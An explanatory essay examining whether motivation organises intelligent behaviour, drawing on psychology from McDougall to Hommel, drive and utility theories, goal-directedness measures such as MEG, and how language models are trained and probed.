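# Is motivation a primary organising principle of intelligent behaviour in humans and artificial systems?

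## What it would mean for motivation to organise behaviour

Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards some outcome. Suppose two people buy the same running shoes, one because he has had bad news from his doctor and wants to get healthier, and the other because she is preparing for a marathon. An observer who knows their reasons can predict different behaviour from each. The marathon runner will probably lengthen her runs month by month, turn down a party the night before a long one, and ease off after the race. The patient has less reason to care about running in particular, so he may switch to swimming if his knees start to hurt, and he is more likely than she is to cut down on salt. The two buyers come from *Motivation*, a MediaVillage essay in which the advertising researcher Bill Harvey suggests that motives may be a requirement of intelligence.

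On the strongest version of this view, motives determine what an intelligent system attends to, learns, chooses and works at. Some researchers extend the idea to AI systems that produce text. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) call motivation a "coherent organizing construct" for what such models do. Some psychologists answer that a motive is only a name people give to the output of lower-level processes. Others would put habits, situations or learned roles first. Part of the disagreement arises because the parties do not always mean the same thing by "motivation" or "primary".

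### Starting and directing

Psychologists posit motivation because an animal's surroundings alone do not determine what it does. A rat that eats at noon may ignore the same food an hour later because something inside it has changed. *Histamine and motivation* notes that an animal may do opposite things in exactly the same context at different times, so a fixed link between stimulus and response is a poor model of its behaviour.

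Motivation has two functions, which *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* calls activational and directional. Activation covers whether an animal acts, and how vigorously and persistently. Direction covers what it moves towards or away from. The two can vary separately. For example, two athletes may follow the same training plan while one of them barely tries. Simpson and Balsam (2016), in *The Behavioral Neuroscience of Motivation*, include both functions in the phrase "the energizing of behavior in pursuit of a goal". In an older definition quoted in *The dark side of emotion*, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra more cautiously called motivation a "rough label" for the lasting states that make an animal begin and keep up actions leading to particular outcomes.

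None of these definitions includes a feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment that suggests why. Researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and were willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and angry faces had the opposite effect. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. The effect appeared only in people who were already thirsty, so the faces seem to have changed the strength of an existing motive rather than created a new one. If motivation can change without any change in feeling, we can ask whether a rat or a computer program has it without settling whether either feels anything.

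### Goals and their neighbours

A goal is a represented outcome that a system selects and adjusts its actions to bring about. William James illustrated this in 1890 by contrasting iron filings with Romeo. If a card separates the filings from a magnet, they press against the card indefinitely, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it, changing his path to reach the same end. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The agent must know what its actions bring about in the present situation, and it must use an internal representation of the desired outcome to select and regulate them.

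A habit, by contrast, is a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the agent still wants the outcome. A habit and a goal-directed action can look the same, so psychologists tell them apart with a procedure called reward devaluation. As Verschure and colleagues describe it, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, pairs that food with a treatment that causes nausea, and then returns the rat to the lever. If the rat no longer presses, it had been pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing even though the food is now associated with nausea, the lever itself was triggering the response.

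A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, which an observer can infer from what a person chooses or says. It need not lead to any effort, since many people would rather be fit but don't exercise. Utility represents preferences as numbers, so if a person prefers A to B, the utility of A, u(A), is greater than u(B). This works only when the preferences are consistent. No set of numbers can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Even utilities that fit a person's choices perfectly only describe those choices, since an economist can assign utilities to a shopper who has never calculated one.

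An outcome is an incentive for a system if making it depend on success changes how hard or how well the system works. The test compares a condition in which the outcome depends on success with one in which it does not. If a runner prefers having a medal to going without but runs the same time whether or not there is one to win, medals are a preference of hers but not an incentive.

"Reward" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Psychologists have used it both for the pleasure an outcome gives and for the outcome's power to make an animal pursue it, but Berridge's work on rats showed that the two can occur separately. He and his colleagues judged a rat's pleasure from its face, since rats, like human infants, respond to sweet tastes with characteristic movements of the mouth and tongue. When the researchers destroyed nearly all of a rat's dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, the rat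 stopped seeking food but still showed normal pleasure at a sweet taste. Electrically stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat eagerly without enjoying the food any more than before. Berridge calls the motivation to pursue an outcome "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to what a system did and uses to adjust the system, which doesn't imply that the system wants the number.

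Psychologists also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is motivation to do something for its own sake, out of interest or enjoyment, while extrinsic motivation comes from what the activity leads to, such as pay, praise or avoiding punishment. Most runners have some of each, and the mixture helps predict who will keep running when there is no race. A large payment sometimes weakens the interest a person already had. Curiosity is the standard example of intrinsic motivation, and it is hard to explain if every motive must come from a bodily need. A 1985 neuroscience textbook, summarised in *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel’s Principles*, had to count curiosity as a drive even though it corrects no imbalance in the body.

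### Three claims

The claim that motivation is the primary organising principle of intelligent behaviour can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The predictive claim is that a system's motives predict its behaviour across situations better than other variables do, including the situation, past behaviour, ability and habit. A fair test first measures motives by some means other than the behaviour being forecast. If the only evidence that a woman is motivated to run is that she runs, her motive adds nothing to a forecast based on her running. The test then uses the measured motives to forecast what the same individuals will do in several settings, and compares the results with forecasts from the competing variables. The claim fails if a count of the woman's runs last month predicts next month's runs as well as her reasons do, and adding her reasons to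 the count barely improves the forecast. It also fails if motives predict behaviour well in the setting where researchers measured them but poorly in others.

The causal claim is that motivational states inside a system control many of its behaviours at once. Hunger is the easiest example. Withholding food, lowering blood sugar or stimulating certain brain cells can each make a rat hungry, and a hungry rat eats more, works harder at a lever and accepts worse-tasting food. If each cause acts on each behaviour separately, there are nine causal links (3 × 3). If all three causes act through one state, there are six (3 + 3), and the three behaviours should rise and fall together whichever cause is used. The claim is weakened if they don't, or if changing the supposed state leaves most behaviour unchanged.

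The state may not be a single thing, however. Verschure and colleagues argue that goals emerge from the interaction of perceptual, emotional, cognitive and motor processes, and that the brain has no central "goal nucleus". This view is compatible with the causal claim, because many processes can control behaviour together. But anyone who holds both needs to explain what an experimenter should change in order to change the goal.

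The necessity claim is that no system can behave intelligently without motives. Supporting cases cannot prove this, however many there are, but one clear counterexample would refute it. Such a counterexample would be a system that solves unfamiliar problems and works around obstacles, but in which researchers who examine its workings find no represented outcome guiding its behaviour. The claim risks becoming true by definition if success at a hard task is treated as proof of a motive. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a narrower version for AI. It argues that doing well on long, difficult problems requires holding on to a target as obstacles arise, which looks like wanting from the outside. The post acknowledges that its argument is vague and that a system trained towards some target need not want that particular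 target. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that capable systems behave as if they wanted things, which is less than the necessity claim requires.

These claims are easy to confuse. Hunger makes everyone in a canteen eat, but if they are all equally hungry, an observer cannot use it to predict who will take the soup. A motive can also predict behaviour without causing it. Suppose a doctor's warning produces both the reason a man gives for running and the training plan his wife pins to the fridge. If the plan is what makes him run, his stated reason predicts his running but does not cause it. Even if motives governed the behaviour of every living animal, they might not be necessary for intelligent behaviour, because a machine might still behave intelligently without them.

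### From instincts to goals

The British psychologist William McDougall took the strong view in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), where he called inherited instincts the "essential springs or motive powers of all thought and action". He defined an instinct as a disposition to notice objects of a certain kind, feel a particular emotion on noticing them and act on them in a particular way, so it governs attention as well as movement. He took persistence as the mark of striving. An animal tries harder when it meets an obstacle, and stops only when it reaches the goal, a stronger impulse takes over or it is exhausted. *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), by John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, gave psychology the aim of "prediction and control of behavior" and denied introspection any essential part in it. Behaviourists came to reject "goal" and "intention" as unscientific.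 McDougall replied, in a debate printed as *Fundamentals of Psychology* (1929), that a thousand hands will all jerk back when stuck with a pin, but a man who has decided to keep still will leave his hand on the table. He argued that a psychologist who refuses to ask the man about it can make no use of that fact. According to *The Psychologist*, the theoretical position of McDougall's 1908 book soon vanished from social psychology.

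Other behaviourists accepted purpose again, provided they could define it by what animals do. When Edward Tolman blocked the routes his rats had learned through a maze, they found new ones to the goal. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) he defined purpose by persistence and teachability, a definition broad enough to include the single-celled Paramecium. He also placed "intervening variables" between situation and response. In an example from UTEP's *Edward Tolman*, hours without food produce a "demand" for food. Henry Murray, who studied people, listed human needs in 1938, and later psychologists proposed many more, including needs for competence and belonging. In Clark Hull's simpler theory of 1943, a bodily deficit produces a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes the animal to act, and whatever reduces the drive serves as a reward. According to Berridge, brain-stimulation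 experiments in the 1960s did the most to move the field from drives to incentives. Newer work also supports this shift. In one study, mice worked to switch on the brain cells that made them eat, which they should have avoided if hunger were simply unpleasant. By then cognitive psychology and early AI had made goals respectable again. Early AI programs chose actions by whether they would attain a goal, but Verschure and colleagues object that the designers wrote the goals in by hand, which left open where an agent's goals come from.

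### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in a passage in small pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and gives every possible next piece a probability. To write, the software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. During training on enormous amounts of existing text, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal settings to make the piece that really came next more probable. Since people in the training texts want things and act accordingly, a network that predicts them well has to represent what they want. It can therefore represent a motive without having that motive itself, as a novelist can.

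Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers, score them (with human raters, other models or automatic checks) and adjust the network so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The scores are rewards in the machine-learning sense. The resulting model acts by default as a certain character, which is called its role or, in some papers, its persona. The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it writes, can change the role, for instance by telling the model that it is a strict examiner. The network's settings stay fixed in ordinary use, so if a model seems to acquire a new motive halfway through a conversation, the change comes from the text so far or from chance in how words are picked.

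Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a passage. A probe is a small model trained to read some piece of information from them. Researchers might record activations on a thousand passages in which the narrator wants to win and a thousand in which the narrator does not care, train the probe to tell the two sets apart, and try it on new passages. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the network. They add the difference between the two sets' average activations to the network's activations during some other task and see whether its behaviour changes. This is the nearest equivalent to making a rat hungry, so it gives evidence about the causal claim that a probe alone cannot. However, a large enough change to the activations will disrupt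 almost anything a model does, so a careful experimenter repeats the run with random patterns of the same size and checks that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

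## The case that goals organise behaviour

An animal usually has several needs at once, but it can attend to only a few things at a time, and it cannot look for water in one place while looking for food in another. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued that such an animal must have some way to rank its activities and interrupt them. His argument is a good place to start because it doesn't depend on any particular list of human needs or on what motivation feels like.

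### Many needs and limited attention

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do. He pointed out that almost everything a person does serves several motives at once, while most programs of the time worked towards a single goal. In his reply, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed that the difference was real but thought a few fairly simple mechanisms could account for much of it.

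Simon assumed that the brain does most of its work serially, with only a few processes running at any moment. He estimated that these processes affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second. A system like this needs rules for stopping, or the first goal it took up would occupy it forever. Simon gave four such rules. A woman looking for a flat may stop because she has found exactly what she wanted, because she has found one that is good enough (which Simon called "satisficing"), because she has run out of time, or because she has tried every agency in town without success.

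While one goal occupies the system, others can wait in a queue. This works only if meeting all the needs takes a small part of the available time and each need arises early enough to be met in time. Hunger, for example, has to begin long before starvation. How long depends on how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more.

Some needs can't wait, so Simon added an interrupt system that keeps checking for urgent needs during the main activity and can set that activity aside. In his account, a drive grows with the hours since the animal last ate or drank, and it interrupts when it passes a threshold. Suppose hunger and thirst both interrupt at 60 points, but hunger grows by 4 points an hour and thirst by 10, because the body stores less water than food. Thirst will then interrupt after 6 hours and hunger after 15. A loud noise or an anxious thought can also interrupt,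 and Simon thought that much of what people call emotion accompanies such interruptions.

Simon's argument supports the causal claim, since whichever need occupies the animal affects both what it looks for and what it does. But Simon used "motivation" to mean "that which controls attention at any given time", so motivation controls attention by definition, and even a slamming door would count as a motive for a second or two. His argument does not show that an animal's standing needs and goals control its attention more than its surroundings do, which is the claim worth testing. It also applies only to systems with several needs and limited attention. A program that only plays chess has no competing needs to rank, so the argument does not show that every intelligent system must have motives.

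### A goal as a set of control loops

Simon also assumed that goals form a hierarchy, in which each activity serves a larger one. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had described such hierarchies in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) as nested feedback loops. A feedback loop has a target, a measurement of how far the present state is from it, and an action that reduces the gap.

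Suppose a man is driving to catch a train at 9:10. It is 8:52, he has 12 kilometres to go and he is doing 36 km/h. At that speed he needs another 20 minutes, so he will be two minutes late. He needs to do 40 km/h. We can describe what he does next as three loops, one inside another:

| Loop | Target | Present state | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | Arrive by 9:10 | On course for 9:12 | 2 minutes | Aim for 40 km/h |
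| Speed | 40 km/h | 36 km/h | 4 km/h | Aim to have the pedal 3 cm down |
| Pedal | 3 cm down | 2 cm down | 1 cm | Push with the foot |

Each loop acts by setting a target for the loop below it. When the road starts to climb, the car drops below its target speed and the man presses the pedal further, probably without thinking about the train. If roadworks keep him below that speed, the expected delay grows until he takes another road or decides to catch a later train.

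A passenger who knows that a driver is trying to catch a train can expect him to adjust the pedal on hills to arrive on time, while one who knows only how far he has pressed it so far would expect him to hold it there and would be wrong at every hill. This is the main reason to think that goals predict behaviour better than a record of past movements does. However, cruise control also keeps a car at 40 km/h on a hill, and few people would say that it has motives. The hierarchy of goals seems to matter more than any single feedback loop. Unlike cruise control, the driver can abandon his target speed when it no longer helps him catch the train.

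Goals also combine in ways that movements don't. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the same big cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat comes to want all three, blending the two known routes will generally not give it a good route. It has to combine the goals first and then work out a route. An observer who knows the combined goal can do the same, and so predict a route the rat has never taken.

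### How goals select actions

Control loops explain how a person corrects an action but not how he chooses one. In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel (2021) tried to explain both without assuming that the brain has a special part for goals. In his account, when a movement has an effect, the brain stores the two together in an event file. One file might link a reach of the right hand with the sight and feel of a grasped cup. Later, activating the memory of the effect also activates the movement. The same memory therefore lets a person grasp a cup on purpose and check whether he has succeeded.

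On this account, a goal is a set of selection criteria that come from bodily drives, acquired needs such as the need for achievement or company, and instructions. Each criterion activates every event file that contains a matching effect, the files compete, and the best match usually controls the movement. For example, a right-handed woman may want to grasp a cup quickly, reliably and without much effort. She could use her right hand, left hand or right foot, but she uses her right hand because it meets the most criteria. If she only wanted to grasp something, all three would match equally well and her choice would be random. Vague goals should therefore produce more variable behaviour than specific ones, a prediction experimenters can test.

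One action can also serve several needs. If someone is hungry and wants to see her friends, inviting them to dinner meets both needs, while cooking for herself or joining them at the cinema meets only one. Hommel therefore rejects the idea that people pursue one coherent goal at a time, and with it the tidy hierarchy in the example of the driver. In his view, a man packing for a holiday may be trying to pack quickly, save space and do it with his daughter, and these criteria need not serve any single higher goal. Simon had partly anticipated this view. He wrote that when a gentleman dresses for dinner and eats roast beef with a knife and fork, we could just as well say that his goal is to dine in his dinner jacket as to satisfy his hunger.

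Hommel draws on three kinds of evidence. Before people make a movement that will bring up a picture of a face or a house, the brain areas that respond to faces or houses become active. People who press a wrong key often press the right one immediately afterwards, and even when they don't, they respond more slowly on the next trial. People also behave differently in the same situation, such as eating more when they are hungry. Hommel concedes that the early brain activity may be a by-product, and that a system driven entirely by its surroundings could also predict and check the results of its actions. Only the differences in behaviour within one situation require internal criteria. His theory therefore supports a modest version of the causal claim, in which internal states affect which action a person takes but no single motive has to control behaviour.

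### Goals in memory and in companies

If goals organise more than movement, they should also affect how people divide up and remember what they see. Experience is continuous, but people can say where one event ended and the next began. Khemlani, Harrison and Trafton (2015), in *Episodes, events, and models*, review a study in which Zacks and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched everyday activities, then showed them the same activities again and asked them to mark the boundaries between events. Brain activity during the first viewing rose just before the points they later marked, so they were apparently dividing up what they saw before anyone asked them to. People also group small events into larger ones. For example, washing a plate is part of washing the dishes, which is part of cleaning the kitchen. When people describe events from memory, they mention the larger ones more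 often.

Larger events often correspond to goals, which fits the view that goals structure memory. But a change of goal is only one of the cues people use to divide experience into events. In stories, they also mark a boundary when the characters or the location change, or when someone picks up a different object. Khemlani and colleagues' computer model records changes in goals, places, people and objects. How the brain weighs these cues against one another was still unknown when they wrote. The evidence shows that goals help organise memory, but not that they are the primary organiser.

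Researchers have tested the idea of targets and gaps most extensively in companies. This work began with Simon, James March and Richard Cyert at Carnegie Tech in the 1940s and 1950s, and is known as the Carnegie School. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* (Audia, Laureiro Martinez and Newark, 2024) describes the school's view that decision-makers have several goals and attend to them one after another. Each goal has an aspiration level, which is the performance that counts as good enough. When performance reaches that level, attention moves to another goal that is still unmet. When performance is below it, managers look for a solution and stop at the first one that seems adequate.

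Aspiration levels generally rise with success and fall with failure, and also depend on how comparable firms are doing. Suppose a company earned 8% on its assets last year while its rivals earned 10%, and its managers settle on 9% as good enough. They will be content with 9.5% this year but will look for changes if they earn 8.5%, even though that is better than last year's result.

Greve (2023), in *Structuring the situation*, puts the evidence at well over 200 studies. Most examine profitability and find that it triggers changes in many areas, including research spending, new products, alliances and strategy. More specific goals lead to more specific changes. For example, firms with a disappointing market share change their position in the market, and accidents lead to safety improvements. Goals also interact. Airlines with both low profits and a poor safety record buy safer aircraft, though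 one might expect them to put off the purchase. Greve suggests that their managers may see the combination as a threat to the company's survival.

These studies are good evidence that the gap between a target and a result predicts what a company will do. They are weaker evidence about the motives of the people in it. The company assigns the goals, and Greve notes that employees may feel no commitment to them. He also notes that there is little evidence on whether individual employees satisfice. Performance reviews and bonuses might produce the pattern even if nobody cared about the goal itself. But Greve also reports that when a company turns a broad goal into a number, managers narrow their attention to that number. So the exact target can affect what people attend to, whatever their reasons for accepting it.

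### A mind run by drives

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner went further than any of these authors and designed a whole mind around drives. In his Psi theory every goal, even solving an abstract puzzle, goes back to a small, fixed set of built-in needs. The bodily ones include food, water and freedom from injury. Signs of acceptance from other people satisfy a social need for affiliation. The mind also needs certainty, which it gains by exploring and loses when its predictions fail, and competence, which it gains by succeeding. Each need has a target value, and a shortfall produces a proportional urge. The mind learns which situations have satisfied an urge, and those situations become its goals.

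Several motives can be active together, but only one controls behaviour at any time. Which one depends on the strength of the urge and how likely the mind thinks it is to be satisfied. The simplest rule would be to multiply the two. If thirst has a strength of 0.6 and the chance of finding water is 90%, thirst scores 0.54. If hunger has a strength of 0.8 but the chance of finding food is only 50%, hunger scores 0.40, so the mind looks for water even though hunger is the stronger urge. But after a few sips, thirst's score would drop below 0.40, and the mind would stop drinking while still thirsty to look for food. Dörner prevents this with a selection threshold, which works like a bonus added to the current motive's score. With a bonus of 0.2, hunger takes over only when thirst's score, before the bonus, falls below 0.20.

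The state of the needs also adjusts how the mind thinks, including how widely it searches its memory, how detailed its plans are and how often it checks its surroundings. Dörner treats emotions as combinations of these settings. Programmers have built working software on the theory, such as Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, so the design is coherent enough to run. This shows that drives could organise a mind, but not that they organise human minds. Psi theory has many adjustable parameters, and most of its predictions are only that one thing will rise or fall with another. Researchers can tune simulated agents until they behave like people with different personalities, but matching behaviour after the fact is easier than predicting it.

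### Why consistent preferences matter

For artificial agents, the argument usually starts from preferences instead of needs. Imagine a holiday-booking program that prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Athens, and will pay €1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Berlin. A dealer offers it Athens, then Cairo, then Berlin, for €1 each. It accepts every offer and ends up with the ticket it started with and €3 less. After a hundred rounds it has lost €300. The dealer can't do this to a program that ranks the three cities in a consistent order, because that program stops trading once it holds its top-ranked ticket.

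Designers therefore have a reason to give agents consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent has them. The dealer needs an agent that pays at every step, never looks ahead and never changes its mind. An agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse any trade for a ticket it had already given up. It may also never meet such a dealer.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent's preferences are consistent in a stronger sense that also covers gambles. Their theorem has four conditions:

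- Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.

For any agent that meets all four conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose an agent ranks Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo last. We set u(Athens) = 1 and u(Cairo) = 0, then vary the odds of a gamble between those two until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Berlin. If that happens at a 70% chance of Athens, u(Berlin) = 0.7. The theorem implies that the agent would give up Berlin for an 80% chance of Athens,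 because 0.8 is more than 0.7.

The theorem does not prove that any real agent meets its conditions, and people often violate them. Nor does it prove that an agent that meets them calculates utilities. It also places almost no limit on what the agent wants, so an agent that wants only to sit still can meet the conditions. Researchers have fitted utilities to language models' choices in a similar way, but the fit alone does not show that those utilities affect how the models work.

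### Reward and motivation in machines

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will acquire the abilities that researchers usually study separately, such as perception, memory, planning and language. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To succeed, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. If they are right, a single objective could organise everything an intelligent system learns.

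"Reward is enough" presents this as a hypothesis and gives no guarantee of how much experience such an agent would need. Even if reward is enough, other things may be too. Language models acquire many of the same abilities by learning to predict text, before developers train them on rewards. A system trained on rewards also does not necessarily end up pursuing them.

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri notes that AI does well on verbal and numerical tasks but has had much less success in the physical world, and he thinks this is because it lacks motivation. A mildly hungry person may stay in her chair, but strong hunger sends her out into the cold to find food. Hunger also makes the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. Suri doubts that the worm has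 anything like the feelings people report, and concludes that machines could also become motivated without such feelings.

A small experiment with a neural network gives this some support. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, Shuvaev and colleagues added motivation to a network's learning algorithm as an extra parameter. The network could then change its behaviour to suit its current goal without relearning its surroundings each time, which is an advantage for a robot whose needs vary. But the worm shows only that motivation can be simple, and robots may struggle for other reasons, such as clumsy hands or too little training data about the physical world. Engineers could test Suri's claim by building two robots with the same body and training, giving only one of them needs that rise and fall, and seeing whether it copes better with unfamiliar situations.

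### The objection that everything has a goal

A serious objection to all of these arguments is that goals and utilities don't explain behaviour if we can attribute them to any system. Whatever a system does, we can invent a utility function that it maximises, by giving a utility of 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. We could say that its goal is to set the room to 20°, but we could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

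In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues reply that what matters is how much a goal improves our predictions. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They compare two forecasts of the system's behaviour, one that assumes it is pursuing a certain utility function, more or less competently, and one that guesses at random. They call the difference maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision among n options, the formula is:

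MEG = the maximum, over all values of β, of the average of [ln p(d) − ln(1/n)]

where p(d) = exp(β × U(d)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U) over all n options

Here d is the option the system takes, U(d) is the utility we expect from it, and we average over what the system actually does. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the forecast gives every option the same probability, and as β grows it puts more weight on the best option. We let β vary because an agent that often chooses badly may still be pursuing a goal. For each level of success, the formula uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so we assume nothing about the system except its goal and competence.

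MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best forecast has β = ln 2, which gives p(towards the cheese) = 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, the mouse's actual rate. The average log probability of its choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that ignored the cheese would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, which MacDermott and colleagues accept because behaviour that consistent is equally unlikely to be an accident.

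To block the invented utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues define utility over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, rather than over actions. The rock then scores 0, because it has only one option and there is nothing to predict. But the thermostat gets ln 5, the highest possible score, if we treat its fixed output as a choice among five settings and the temperature of the room as the outcome. The score therefore depends heavily on what we count as a choice and as an outcome, which MacDermott and colleagues list among the limitations of their measure. They point out, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, because any system that always responds in the same way scores the maximum towards its own actions.

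The score also does not measure how much a system wants something. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff. Its score fell when they made its moves more random. Its score for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as reaching it, even though the agent still behaved perfectly. The larger area made it easier to succeed by luck, so success was weaker evidence of a goal.

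### What critics say about the measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no score of this kind can be objective. One of their examples is a maze with no cheese, where a mouse that searches every corner and a mouse that wanders aimlessly both score 0 because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. This seems to be their weakest point. An experimenter can always put cheese in the maze, and MacDermott and colleagues already treat a score of 0 as a lack of evidence, not as proof that there is no goal.

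Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these predict the same run. An experimenter can rule some of them out by offering different food or feeding the mouse beforehand, much as reward devaluation separates goals from habits. But there will always be a more precise description that the experiments have not yet ruled out. In practice, a description only needs to be precise enough to predict behaviour in the situations we care about, so the goal we attribute to the mouse depends partly on which situations those are.

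Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To score either mouse, we have to model what each expects the other to do. With one existing method, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit because people and AI agents mostly act among others.

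They also think looking inside the system may not solve the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. The predictive claim can still hold, because it is only about forecasts, but a high score is not enough to support the causal claim.

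How we explain behaviour can depend on which goal we consider. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model was told to move through a grid to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, so a failure could reflect a lack of ability instead of the lack of a goal. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal square and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A researcher who measured only progress towards the goal square would have put the detours down to random error, though many of them led to the key. The model could have had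 a second goal of collecting keys, or it could have learned from its training texts that keys in puzzles usually open something. Its moves alone don't tell us which explanation is right.

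## The case that motives are labels for other processes

Saying that a language model picks up useless keys because it wants keys adds little to the fact that it keeps picking them up. Psychologists often explain human behaviour in a similar way, saying that people explore because they need to feel competent, or join clubs because they need to belong. Murayama and Jach (2025) argue in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* that motives like these are labels for patterns in people's behaviour and experience, and that other processes cause the behaviour.

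Their article appeared online in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2024 and was printed in 2025 with 25 short commentaries by other researchers and a response. The dispute is mainly about the causal claim, because Murayama and Jach accept that motives help predict what people do.

### What a motive leaves unexplained

Their main example is the need for competence, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan described in 1985 as a basic need to experience mastery and success. This need seems to explain behaviour that hunger can't, such as why monkeys work at puzzles, or why people study a subject for years and explore places that offer no obvious reward. On this account, a boy spends his evenings taking radios apart because he needs to feel competent.

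But this doesn't tell us what happens inside the boy. Something in him has to notice that he doesn't understand the radio, judge that finding out is worth an evening, and get him to pick up the screwdriver. If we say that his need for competence does all this, we have in effect put a small motivated agent inside him, and we then have to explain why that agent does what it does. Putting another agent inside the first would raise the same question. Murayama and Jach call such a motive a black box, because we can see the resulting behaviour but not the process that produces it.

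They worry that a motive seems to explain so much that researchers stop looking for the process behind it. They don't think that explaining behaviour by motives is circular. A psychologist who proposes a need for competence after watching people explore can predict that they will also look for feedback on their work, which she has not yet observed.

The criticism applies mainly to high-level motives, which psychologists use to explain a wide range of complex behaviour. Murayama and Jach say that hunger and thirst can be black boxes too, but these explain fewer behaviours and have clearer physical causes. They suspect that a need for competence sounds convincing partly because it resembles hunger, although no single bodily state seems to correspond to it.

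They also object more to the idea that motives start behaviour than to the idea that motives direct it. They describe direction as a change in the utility of outcomes. Hunger raises the utility of food and thirst raises that of water, but neither has to set the animal moving. A goal can work the same way. A pupil who wants to beat her classmates will be more pleased to come first than one who only wants to understand the subject. So their criticism does not directly apply to goals that select among actions, though they complain that most theories don't explain how a person adopts one goal rather than another.

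### Why vague motives block causal inference

Psychologists define a high-level motive by the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so they have no independent way to separate one motive from another. For example, the need for competence might be a source of intrinsic motivation or a part of it. It also overlaps with self-esteem, the belief that one can do a particular task, and the sense of being in control. Researchers sometimes give different motives the same name or the same motive different names.

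Uncertainty about what a motive includes matters most when researchers want to know what the motive causes. Murayama and Jach imagine researchers using surveys to find out whether satisfying the need for competence improves maths results. The researchers have to decide whether to control for self-esteem. Suppose that pupils who feel competent in the autumn score 10 points higher in the summer exam than pupils who don't, but that the gap is only 3 points among pupils with equal self-esteem. If self-esteem is a separate trait that makes pupils feel competent and also helps them in exams, the researchers should control for it, and the effect of feeling competent is about 3 points. If self-esteem is part of feeling competent, controlling for it removes some of the effect they want to measure, and 10 points is the better estimate. Surveying more pupils would not show which estimate to use, because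 that depends on what "feeling competent" includes.

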